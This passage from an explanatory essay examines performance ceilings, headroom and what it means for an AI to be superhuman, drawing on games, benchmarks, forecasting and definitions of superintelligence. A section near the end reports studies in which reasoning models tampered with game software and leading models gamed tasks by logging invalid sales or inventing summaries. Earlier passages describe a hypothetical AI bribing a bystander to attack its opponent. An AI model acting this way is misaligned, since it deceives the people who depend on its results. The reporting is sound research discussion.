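Cepheus won less than a tenth of the most that could be won from Polaris, which had narrowly beaten professional players in 2008. It won even less from Hyperborean, although Hyperborean was much easier to exploit. Head-to-head results are therefore a poor measure of how far a player is from perfect play.

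Unlike the random player in rock-paper-scissors, Cepheus profits from its opponents' mistakes, because some poker decisions lose money even against an opponent who makes no attempt to exploit them. On its website, Cepheus won 87 thousandths per game from the top fifth of regular players, more than the 50 that professionals commonly aim for against weaker opponents. A program that studied each player's habits might have won more, but it would have risked becoming exploitable.

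### Ceilings set by chance and missing information

When outcomes depend on chance, the best possible score can be well below perfect. Nobody can predict the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. In a short test, a guesser can do better by luck, with about a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which gives 60% accuracy. Guessing heads on 60% of tosses, to match the coin's frequency, gives only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. In general, the best predictor always picks the most likely outcome given the available information, and its accuracy is the average probability of those outcomes.

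Missing information has the same effect, even when nothing is left to chance. The top card of a shuffled deck is already fixed, but a player who hasn't seen it can guess its suit correctly only a quarter of the time. If they have seen the bottom card, they can guess one of the other three suits and be right 13 times in 51, about 25.5%. A more intelligent player with the same information could not do better. Any claim about a ceiling should therefore state what information the player has.

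Errors in a test's answer key limit the score that correct answers can earn. Suppose a multiple-choice exam has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Someone who answers every question correctly will score 950. A system that scores 960 must have matched at least ten of the key's errors, perhaps because the key was in its training data. It would rank above the perfect solver despite giving at least ten wrong answers.

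### Unlimited computation and real hardware

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that games like chess have a solution in principle. A short program with unlimited time and memory could find it by backward induction. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions. A computer that examined a trillion positions a second would need more than 10^20 years to examine 10^40 of them. The proof for Othello needed only a small fraction of that game's positions, and a proof for chess might too, but Takizawa thinks chess may still require theoretical breakthroughs.

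The best performance possible on a given computer in a given time is a separate limit, usually below perfect performance. It is also harder to find, because proving that a program reaches it means showing that no other program could do better on the same machine in the same time. A chess program with ten seconds to choose a move could play almost as well as any program can in that time and still be far from perfect.

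The usual definitions of weakly and strongly solved games allow for this by requiring the strategy to run on reasonable resources, which leaves some room for judgment. The checkers program stores only about ten million positions from its proof, and may need to search for about two minutes to fill in a missing part. Takizawa describes his Othello result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, because some positions take a lot of computation.

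In many practical problems, a nearly optimal answer is good enough and takes much less computation to find. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether computational limits will hold AI back, gives the example of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. They knew this without finding the shortest route because they had proved a lower bound on its length. The essay notes that removing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation.

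### What a known ceiling rules out

Yudkowsky writes that a perfect player may win, draw or lose depending on the game, so optimality doesn't correspond to any particular level of results. He keeps it on the scale because only a known limit on performance can rule out a strongly superhuman system.

The limit doesn't have to be exact. The bound on the world tour shows that no AI, however intelligent, could shorten the 2007 route by more than about 0.05%. An AI could still find an equally good route much faster, because the bound applies only to length.

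Without a proven bound, people have only their impressions of how much better performance could get. Go masters had to revise theirs after playing against AlphaGo.

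## Why simple domains break the ordering

People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly after a little practice, so a perfect program can only match them. That program is both par-human and optimal, which look like separate levels in chess. In Go, even masters can only estimate how far they are from perfect play.

### Tic-tac-toe from start to finish

In tic-tac-toe, X moves first, and play continues until someone has three in a row or the board is full. Ferry (2001) counts 255,168 possible games in *Number of complete games of n X n tic-tac-toe*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). In a companion entry, Ferry counts 131,184 games that X wins, and OEIS lists 77,904 that O wins, which leaves 46,080 draws.

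Many of these games share positions. A poster by the design studio Dubberly starts with 986,410 boards, one for every order in which the players could fill the squares. Removing duplicates leaves 6,046, and removing boards where someone plays on after a win leaves 5,478. If rotations and mirror images count as one position, there are 765.

Backward induction solves 765 tic-tac-toe positions almost instantly. A patient person could begin by hand, because Cox's *Number of legal tic-tac-toe (or noughts and crosses) positions after n plays* lists just 15 full boards and 57 positions after eight moves. The result is a draw, so the game is worth 0.5 to each side if a win scores 1 point and a draw scores ½.

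People can secure that half point with a short list of rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used this one in a 1972 program, which always followed the first rule that applied:

1. Complete three in a row.
2. Block the opponent's two in a row.
3. Make a fork, which creates two threats at once.
4. Stop the opponent from making a fork.
5. Take the center.
6. Take the corner opposite one the opponent holds.
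7. Take any empty corner.
8. Take any empty side.

Stopping a fork in tic-tac-toe takes some care. If X holds two opposite corners and O holds the center, O has to play on a side, because a corner move would let X fork.

A computer needs very little to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) gives a 22-entry table that is enough for a program never to lose. In 1952, a program called OXO played the game perfectly on a computer at the University of Cambridge, 15 years before any chess program won a tournament game against a person.

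*Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993) found that children pick up the rules one at a time. Siegler and Crowley report that the nine-year-olds who did not yet use forks still judged forking to be smarter than their own approach of winning or blocking. A perfect program can beat a child at that stage, so it is superhuman compared with that child. Once the child learns to make and stop forks, the same program is no longer superhuman.

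Two players can draw without both having reached this stage. *Number of complete "rational" games of n X n tic-tac-toe* (Ferry, 2001) counts only 3,584 drawn games in which the position remains a theoretical draw after every move. The other 42,496 draws each contain at least two errors, because one player gave the opponent a winning position and the opponent then failed to win.

### One program, several levels

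A perfect program draws every game against a trained person, scoring 0.5. It is optimal, because no strategy could score more against that opponent, and efficient, because nobody can suggest a better move. It is also par-human, because the person scores 0.5 too. The usual description of par-human, winning some contests and losing others, doesn't fit, because every game is a draw.

The program also fits Arbital's definition of the lowest level, strictly infrahuman. A strictly infrahuman system can do nothing that its operators can't, and a trained person can find every good move that the program can. Read literally, the definitions put the program at both ends of the scale.

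The lowest level's safety implication also holds, since the program's tactics should never surprise its operators. Arbital notes that a very small domain can make even a more intelligent system predictable if it can act only on the board. In Arbital's counterexample, a program wins in a much larger domain by turning some of its transistors into a radio, getting onto the internet and offering a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent.

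### The headroom condition

As tic-tac-toe shows, a system can be superhuman only where there is headroom, that is, where *c* > *h*. To be strongly superhuman, it needs *a* ≥ *h* + *m*, where *m* is the smallest margin that counts as large. This is possible only if the headroom, *c* − *h*, is at least *m*. Headroom doesn't guarantee that any system has achieved a superhuman score.

A larger game doesn't always have more headroom. Ferry counts about 15 trillion possible games of four-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board, 59 million times as many as on the ordinary 3×3 board. In about 26% of them, every position is a draw under perfect play, compared with 1.4% on the 3×3 board, which suggests that a losing mistake is harder to make on the larger board.

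*Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) gives a more extreme example, a trivial variant of Go in which two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points and the first to fill 181 of them wins. The game has about 10^170 positions, but whoever moves first always wins, whatever moves they make, so a beginner is as good at it as any machine could be.

### Which levels imply which

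Although the levels rest on different comparisons, the result of one comparison sometimes settles another.

An optimal system is efficient. Its score alone, *a*, equals the ceiling, *c*, and its score with a human adviser, *t*, can't exceed that ceiling. So *t* ≤ *a*, and the advice adds nothing. This assumes that the adviser has no information that the ceiling doesn't account for, such as a glimpse of an opponent's cards. The argument also covers only the choice of moves, so a perfect player could still be biased in its estimates of how often opponents make mistakes.

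A system that is efficient relative to the best human is at least as good as that human. If it were worse, the human could improve its score by dictating every move. (The human needs enough time to do so, which rules out very fast contests.)

Other implications fail:

| A system can be | without being | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Superhuman | A perfect tic-tac-toe program |
| Efficient | Superhuman | The same program |
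| Superhuman | Efficient | KataGo, which amateurs can trap with the cyclic attack |
| Superhuman | Optimal | A program that beats everyone but sometimes misses a win |
| Efficient | Optimal | A program that makes only errors no person can spot |

The last case is easy to imagine in checkers. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, masters thought for 97 years that White would always win from a certain position, until the program Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. If an earlier program had made the same mistake, no master could have corrected it.

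"Optimal" can rank above "superhuman" only in domains where it is possible to outperform humans. "Efficient" and "superhuman" have no fixed order, because each can occur without the other.

### Optimal against whom?

The proof that an optimal system is efficient also assumes that "optimal" means optimal against the opponents the system actually meets. Tic-tac-toe shows how the proof fails without this assumption. X can open in a corner, on a side or in the center, and all three openings lead to a draw under perfect play. But seven of O's eight replies to a corner opening lose, all except the center, while only the four side replies lose after a center opening.

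Suppose a beginner at tic-tac-toe picks the first reply at random and then plays perfectly. A perfect player who opens in a corner will win 7/8 of the games and draw the rest, for an average score of 0.94 if a draw counts as half a point. Opening in the center wins only half the games and averages 0.75. If a perfect program always opens in the center, a person can improve its results against this beginner by telling it to start in a corner. The program is optimal in the result it can guarantee but not efficient in its average score.

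Schaeffer and Lake proposed calling a game "ultra-strongly solved" if players know the right result for every position and have a strategy that improves their chances of getting a better result against a fallible opponent. They built a version of this idea into Chinook. Most programs value every draw at zero, but Chinook rated draws from −1/12 to +1/3 of a piece, depending on how hard it would be for the opponent to hold the position. In April 1994 Chinook beat Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion, with three wins, no losses and nine draws. It had announced a draw in each of the three games it went on to win.

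### Marion Tinsley and Chinook

Checkers leaves more room to surpass humans than tic-tac-toe does, but its greatest player, Marion Tinsley, left very little. According to Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996), he lost only seven of the thousands of games he played in the last 45 years of his life, which is at most 0.35% if he played at least 2,000. Two of those losses were to Chinook in 1992, which leaves five earlier ones, but *Checkers Is Solved* gives only three for 1950 to 1991.

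Tinsley's record probably understates how often a perfect opponent could have beaten him. Most of his opponents played for a draw because they saw no point in trying to win. Chinook took more risks, and Tinsley said playing it made him feel young again.

| Match | Tinsley's wins | Chinook's wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonton, 1990 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| London, 1992 | 4 | 2 | 33 |
| Boston, 1994 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

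The one decisive game in 1990 shows that Chinook was not yet efficient, since it would have played better with Tinsley's advice. When Schaeffer played the program's tenth move, Tinsley immediately told him that he would regret it. Chinook was searching twenty moves deep and calculated that it had the advantage. Tinsley later wrote that he had seen the win to the end by move 11, while Chinook would have had to look sixty moves ahead to find it. Schaeffer and Lake later used a stronger version of Chinook to prove that the tenth move loses and that another would have drawn.

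Tinsley narrowly won the 1992 match, 20½ to 18½, which corresponds to a lead of about 18 Elo points. In his lecture slides *One Jump Ahead*, Schaeffer traces one of Tinsley's wins to an error in Chinook's library of opening moves. Another came in the last game, when Chinook was behind and took risks to try to win. Tinsley won a third when Chinook forfeited in a drawn position.

Chinook's ability was also uneven. It was par-human overall but already close to optimal in endings with few pieces. In London it had complete tables for positions with seven or fewer pieces, and 40% of those with eight, as the University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley* records. It played these endings perfectly, apart from some errors the team later found in the tables, but Tinsley knew more about openings.

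Tinsley withdrew because of illness in 1994, which left open whether he or Chinook was better. Chinook then kept the title by drawing a 20-game match with the grandmaster Don Lafferty, in which each side won one game, according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*.

If *h* belongs to the best living player, an AI can become superhuman because that player dies. Tinsley died in April 1995, and by early 1996 the American Checker Federation rated Chinook at 2712 and the best living human at 2632. That 80-point lead gives Chinook an expected score of about 0.61. Some of the lead came from improvements to the program, and some came from Tinsley's death, which lowered the score Chinook had to beat.

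### How much could a perfect player lead by?

Suppose a perfect checkers player beats the best human in 10% of their games and draws the other 90%. Its average score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which gives an Elo lead of

400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.55/0.45) ≈ 35 points

A 35-point lead is small for a player that never makes a mistake. Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, notes that the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide, so 35 points is less than a fifth of a class. The best chess programs lead the best human by about 863 points.

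More generally, if the best human draws a share *d* of the games and loses the rest, the perfect player leads by 400 × log<sub>10</sub>((2 − *d*)/*d*) Elo points.

| Games the human draws | Perfect player's average score | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 35 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 191 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 512 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 920 |

The 10% figure is an assumption, since nobody knows how often a perfect player would have beaten Tinsley. Chinook, which was imperfect, beat him in 5% of their games in London. A perfect player with Chinook's two wins and 37 draws would have scored 20½ points, the same as Tinsley.

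A short match can miss such a small advantage. If a perfect player wins 10% of its games and never loses, its chance of drawing six in a row is 0.9^6, or about 53%. The six draws in Boston are therefore compatible with two equal players, and also with a perfect player facing one who loses 10% of the time. Over 39 games, the chance of drawing every game falls to less than 2%.

Solving checkers proves that nobody can beat the program, but a person who makes no mistakes can still draw with it, as Schaeffer told Discover. A solution alone therefore doesn't prove that the program is better than Tinsley, although Schaeffer's slides suggest that it was the only way to prove this. To be better than a particular person, the program has to reach positions in which that person goes wrong, and then win them. Chinook had become good at this, and it lost only one of 242 games against top players in the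 mid-1990s. Tinsley's losses show that he could go wrong too, so a player could be better than him, though perhaps not by enough to be strongly superhuman.

### Changing the score

If a domain has no headroom, a different scoring rule can create some. Suppose tic-tac-toe players lose if they take longer than a hundredth of a second to move. A program that looks up its moves in a 22-entry table can easily move that fast, but no person can, so the program wins every game against people and is strongly superhuman.

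A program that is optimal but not superhuman under the ordinary rules can become superhuman but not optimal if the rules award points for speed, because it may be far faster than any person but slower than some other program.

Long multiplication is similar. A careful person could in principle match a phone's accuracy, but the phone is much faster and uses far less energy. According to the blog Second Thoughts, a phone can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers using about as much energy as there is in 0.00003 grams of fat.

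A claim that an AI is superhuman can therefore be true under one scoring rule and impossible under another. If the AI and humans tie on accuracy and someone then compares their speed instead, that person is making a different claim.

### Is this a quibble about words?

For a single game where everyone knows the best possible performance, such as tic-tac-toe, it is fair to object that nobody is confused. A writer who cares about the exception can say "superhuman or perfect".

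The distinction matters more for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models, because most have a maximum score. If the best person answers 490 of 500 questions correctly, an AI can lead by at most ten questions, however capable it is. A system slightly better than that person and one vastly better could both score 500. If the best person also scores 500, the test can't show superhuman accuracy.

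Saturation is a related concept. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest observed. If the models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation. The definition of saturation does not mention human scores, because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent. A test can also still distinguish between models that have reached human level.

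MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is a recent example. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as saturated, along with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which several leading models score above 90. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported neither score for these models and have moved to harder tests. The paper warns that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since developers may also omit a test to avoid its cost or to present a model favorably.

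Five hundred problems are too few to separate models at this level. If one model solves 98% of them and another 97%, the difference is five problems, or one percentage point. The standard error of that difference is also about one point if the models' errors are independent, so the gap could easily be luck.

But a saturated benchmark can still show superhuman ability if people do badly on it. If a test allowed an hour to multiply 1,000-digit numbers, every phone would get full marks and no person would finish a single problem. The test would be useless for comparing phones, but it would show that they are all far better than people at multiplication. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near the maximum, and it can show that they are superhuman only if the best human falls short of that maximum.

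A benchmark that is harder for AI may therefore be no better at showing superhuman ability. The ARC puzzles were hard for models for years, but the people LeGris and colleagues tested solved 98.8% of the evaluation set as a group. A perfect score would put an AI only 1.2 percentage points ahead of that group.

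## How much room real-world problems leave above the best humans

The rules of a game and the answer key of a test limit how high anyone can score. Most practical problems have no such limit written down, so people disagree about how far above the best human an AI could get. Some expect a capable AI to find strategies that nobody has thought of. Others expect chance, missing information and slow experiments to keep it fairly close to the human level.

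### Chess on a board and chess in a room

In logical chess, nothing exists beyond the board and the players, so a player can only make legal moves. Two people playing chess in a room can also bribe each other or switch the pieces. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists further options: choosing a move likely to fool this particular opponent, annoying or drugging them, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

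Whether these options raise the ceiling depends on the scoring rule. A player who can always bribe the referee can win every game if the score is whatever result the referee writes down, but most of these options are worthless if cheating counts as a loss.

People can cheat too, so the extra options may also raise *h*, the best human's score. Chess in a room has more headroom than logical chess only if the ceiling rises by more than *h* does.

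### What makes a domain rich

People can't search a rich domain for all the best strategies, and they can't easily use the known rules to prove that an event is impossible or that a goal is out of reach.

Logical tic-tac-toe meets neither condition, and driving through a city meets both. Logical chess is harder to classify. It has at least 10^40 positions, far too many for people to search, but its rules firmly limit what can happen. For example, a pawn can never move backward, and a player with only a king can never give checkmate. *Logical game* classifies real-world chess as rich and logical chess as not rich.

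But the second condition also covers goals, and logical chess is less clear-cut on those. It is easy to prove from the rules that a pawn will never move backward, but nobody has proved whether White can force a win. It makes more sense to treat richness as a matter of degree. Logical tic-tac-toe is at the low end, logical chess and Go are richer, and tic-tac-toe in a room is richer still, because a player in a room can bribe the opponent.

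### The claim that almost all real problems are rich

Arbital claims that almost all real-world problems belong to rich domains, or might do so for all we know. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Almost everything in the real world affects many other things.
2. An agent working on a real problem can therefore affect things that our description of the problem leaves out.
3. Some of these effects could help the agent reach its goal.
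4. People can't list all of the useful ones in advance or prove that there are none.

The first step is basic physics, since even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. But the same example shows that the third step doesn't follow from the first two. As Arbital's unfinished notes point out, an AI probably couldn't use the pebble's pull for anything, because it couldn't pick out an effect it could control.

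The evidence for the last two steps comes from cases where a search found something useful that its designers had overlooked. The standard example is an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies its designs and keeps the best. Its designers wanted a clock circuit, which produces a steady beat, and the algorithm made one by turning transistors into a radio. They could not have predicted this from a list of permitted components, because the list would not include the radio signals in the room.

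*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects similar cases. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store a board large enough to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. In another experiment, programs earned points for producing output close to the contents of certain files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and its competitors perfect scores.

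These examples show that some problems have unexpected routes to a solution. They don't show that almost every problem does, because a collection of surprises leaves out the experiments in which nothing surprising happened.

Arbital's more modest working version of the claim is that we should give at least a 1/3 probability to a superintelligence having strategies that people can't foresee, unless its options are extremely limited. The cutoff is a system that only reports whether statements are provable in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. The 1/3 is a judgment, but a one-in-three chance that people have missed something is a serious problem for a safety plan that depends on their having thought of everything.

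A rich problem doesn't necessarily leave room to do better than the best humans. For example, nobody can rule out a drug that doubles the human lifespan, but that isn't evidence that such a drug is possible.

### AI models that tamper with the game

Language models also sometimes bypass the intended game. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to beat a chess engine. Some altered the state of the game instead of playing it out.

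*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) reports a related test in which OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1 were given a game of tic-tac-toe. Each model took over as X in a position where O already had two threats. X could block only one, so a perfect opponent was certain to win. The written description of the game made clear that a player could also tamper with the software. The models only stated what they would do next and didn't play the game.

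Overall, o3-mini proposed tampering in 37.1% of its answers, r1 in 27.5% and o1 in 17.5%. The instructions made a large difference.

| Instruction to the model | o1 | r1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Do anything to succeed | 28% | 36% | 62% |
| You are evil and aim to win | 11% | 48% | 75% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 81% | 80% |
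| Never consider a losing move | 3% | 0% | 0% |

With the last instruction, all three models quit the game more than half the time, which also avoids losing. The test had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have tampered less. Malmqvist also notes that describing the files in such detail may have suggested tampering to the models.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models on a wider range of tasks, looking for actions that score well but that the model's developers or users didn't intend. In one task, a model had to record sales and could reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. In another, it had to summarize articles, one of which was missing, and could pass the check by inventing a summary.

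Every leading model they tested did something of this kind in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This training raised the rate by between 32% and 170%. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting them give up, reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

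A high score therefore doesn't always show ability in the domain the tester had in mind. The program that crashed its opponents might have lost to a child if the game had run on a computer with more memory. Before calling a system superhuman because *a* > *h*, a tester has to check how the system got its score.

### Chaos and missing information

Even an AI that can use every available strategy may not do much better than people if the ceiling is low. Chaos is one reason why it might be. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially into a large error about the future. If the error doubles every *T* days, starts at *ε* and makes the forecast useless when it reaches *D*, the forecast lasts for

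*T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*D*/*ε*) days

If a forecast's errors double every two days, halving the initial error adds only two more days of useful forecasts, and making it a thousand times smaller adds about 20. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements can't recover information they don't contain.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that such limits exist but points out that people may still be far from them. Hurricane forecasting supports his point, since Google DeepMind's model has beaten the official track forecasts.

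Prediction may also be unnecessary. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen cites advice, usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, a couple can hire a tent for a wedding six months away even though nobody can predict whether it will rain.

Missing information can hold back experts in two ways, which have opposite implications for AI. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list of professions by how well their members perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants are on the good side, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers are on the bad side. He also cites a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who agreed that experts develop reliable intuition only if two things are true:

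- The domain contains stable clues to what will happen.
- The experts get plenty of practice, with quick and clear feedback.

If the clues are missing, even the best possible performance is poor, so an AI will do badly too. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts and the future prices of individual stocks in this group. If only the feedback is missing, an AI may have a lot of room to outperform experts. An intelligence analyst may never find out which judgments were right, but a system trained on thousands of cases with known outcomes could learn to use clues that the analyst had no chance to learn. So we can't judge how well an AI could do just from the fact that experts barely outperform novices.

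Slow experiments delay feedback for AIs as well as humans. If a treatment takes five years to show an effect, even the fastest thinker has to wait five years for the result of a new trial. An AI could still choose better trials, run more of them at once or learn more from old data. But its advantage in discoveries per year would probably still be smaller than in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment.

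### Computational hardness

Another argument for small headroom comes from computer science. For some problems, the time that known methods need to find an exact answer rises steeply as the problem grows. If each added item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster than its rival can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is roughly a million. If the work instead grows with the square of the number of items, the faster computer can handle a thousand times as many.

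The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning against the idea of a sudden explosion in AI ability. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument as follows: most important tasks are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others can; solving these brings only slightly larger rewards, which add up to little in the long run.

Branwen disputes nearly every step of this argument. The hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and some depend on unproved conjectures. Approximate answers are often good enough, as with the world tour described earlier, which is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always detect its location.

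Small advantages can also bring large rewards. In 2016 the best chess program was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which gives an expected score of about 0.94 per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Advantages can compound too. An investor whose money grows 1% more each year than a rival's will have about 64% more after 50 years.

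The reply refutes the claim that hardness is a general reason to expect little from AI, but it doesn't show how much room any particular problem leaves above the best humans. Branwen concludes that anyone who wants to establish limits on what AI can do has to study specific tasks and resources in much more detail.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is one task on which researchers have measured performance, often with the Brier score. If a forecaster assigns probability *p* to an event, the score is 2(1 − *p*)² if the event happens and 2*p*² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

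Sotala describes the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the first year, its best participants, the "superforecasters", had an average Brier score of 0.25, while the others averaged 0.37 (lower is better). These scores are equivalent to always giving a probability of 65% and 57%, respectively, to the outcome that happened. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters did not do much better than guessing, so they had plenty of room for improvement.

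The best possible average score is much harder to find. If the best available information gives an event probability *q*, the best forecast is *q*, and its expected score is 2*q*(1 − *q*). For *q* = 0.9, that is 0.18, so even a perfect forecaster can't average 0 on such questions. Nobody knows the right *q* for most world events, so nobody can calculate that best average.

AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as a continuously updated test, with some questions taken from prediction markets and others generated from databases. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that equaled superforecasters on this test. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reached a similar conclusion about several models in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

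Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The organizers use statistics to adjust for differences between the two sets of questions, and this adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes. The objection is fair, because a value for *h* from 2024 doesn't show how well superforecasters would do today.

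The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving current questions to both professionals and bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how the bot team has scored against the professional team, where a score of 0 means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
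| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were really better, so the bot team was about par-human compared with a team of ten professionals. However, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

A bot did lead another contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, on August 20. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

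Prediction markets are harder to beat than most individual forecasters. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which they could copy. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test did worse than the price. With so many forecasters compared, some would look better by luck, but none reliably beat the price after Dominus corrected for this.

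*AIA Forecaster* found some room for improvement on market prices. On a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets, the AI system did worse than the market, but combining their forecasts gave better results than the market alone. So the AI had information or judgment that the price didn't fully reflect. Neither the AI nor the market was efficient relative to the other, because each one's forecasts improved the other's.

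Nobody knows how much more room there is. The AI systems may score about as well as the best people because both are near the highest achievable score, or because the systems are passing through the human range, as chess programs did in the 1990s. If bots pull clearly ahead of the professionals in future seasons, that will prove there was room to improve. If they level off, that will be weaker evidence that little room remains, because bots and people may be missing the same information.

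### Persuasion

The best human score at persuasion is as uncertain as the highest possible score. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, language models changed more minds than most people did, but we can't tell from that how well the best trial lawyer or salesperson would have done with the same readers.

No one can persuade more than 100% of an audience, and the ceiling is probably lower because some people won't change their minds whatever anyone writes to them. If human behavior is partly unpredictable, even a superintelligence couldn't be sure of persuading a particular person. But it might not need to be sure, since a campaign that moves 1% of voters can win a close election without anyone knowing in advance which voters it will move.

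The limit also depends on what the persuader may do. Someone who can send only one message has fewer options than someone who can talk to a person for months, choose a messenger that person trusts or offer them money. Any estimate of headroom therefore has to specify the audience and the allowed methods. With those fixed, an AI's measured score can set a minimum for the headroom. If the AI persuaded 30% of an audience and the best human persuaded 20%, the headroom would be at least ten percentage points.

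## Superintelligence as superiority in every domain

Estimates of headroom apply to one domain at a time, such as persuading a particular audience, while definitions of superintelligence cover many domains, often every domain in which people think. Anyone who writes such a definition has to decide how to combine a system's results in chess, medicine, persuasion and other domains into a single verdict.

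### Five definitions

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Yudkowsky quotes this definition and treats ultraintelligence as the same concept as superintelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition is looser. *AI as IA* (2025) reports that he defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition applies whatever the intellect runs on and whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly outperform people in one area and are useless outside it.

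Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes "superhuman" from "superintelligent" AI. A superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still beat it at a few tasks. A superintelligent AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it in any practically important domain.

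*From AGI to ASI*, the Google DeepMind report, suggests comparing a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The AI should also be perhaps ten times faster, so it would have about a year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

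| Definition | Standard | Where it applies | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Far better | All intellectual activities | Any individual |
| Bostrom | Far better | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans |
| Yudkowsky | Far better, or optimal | All cognitive domains | All humans |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | People can't compete | All practically important domains | Individuals and real-world groups |
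| *From AGI to ASI* | Reliably better, and faster | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of experts |

Beating "any man" at everything is harder than being cleverer than each person overall. Suppose one person scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in music, and another scores 40 and 90. A machine that scores 70 in both has a higher average than either of them, but it scores lower than the first in mathematics and lower than the second in music. It has to score above 90 in both to satisfy Good's definition. The definition therefore compares the machine with a composite of the best person in every field, although no one person has ever been the best in all of them.

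Comparing an AI with tens of thousands of experts instead of one raises the standard much more in some domains, such as aircraft design, than in others, such as chess. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers. But a company the size of Microsoft, playing Go in 2010, could have done little better than choose its strongest player. In chess, Kasparov once beat "the World", a large crowd that chose its moves together.

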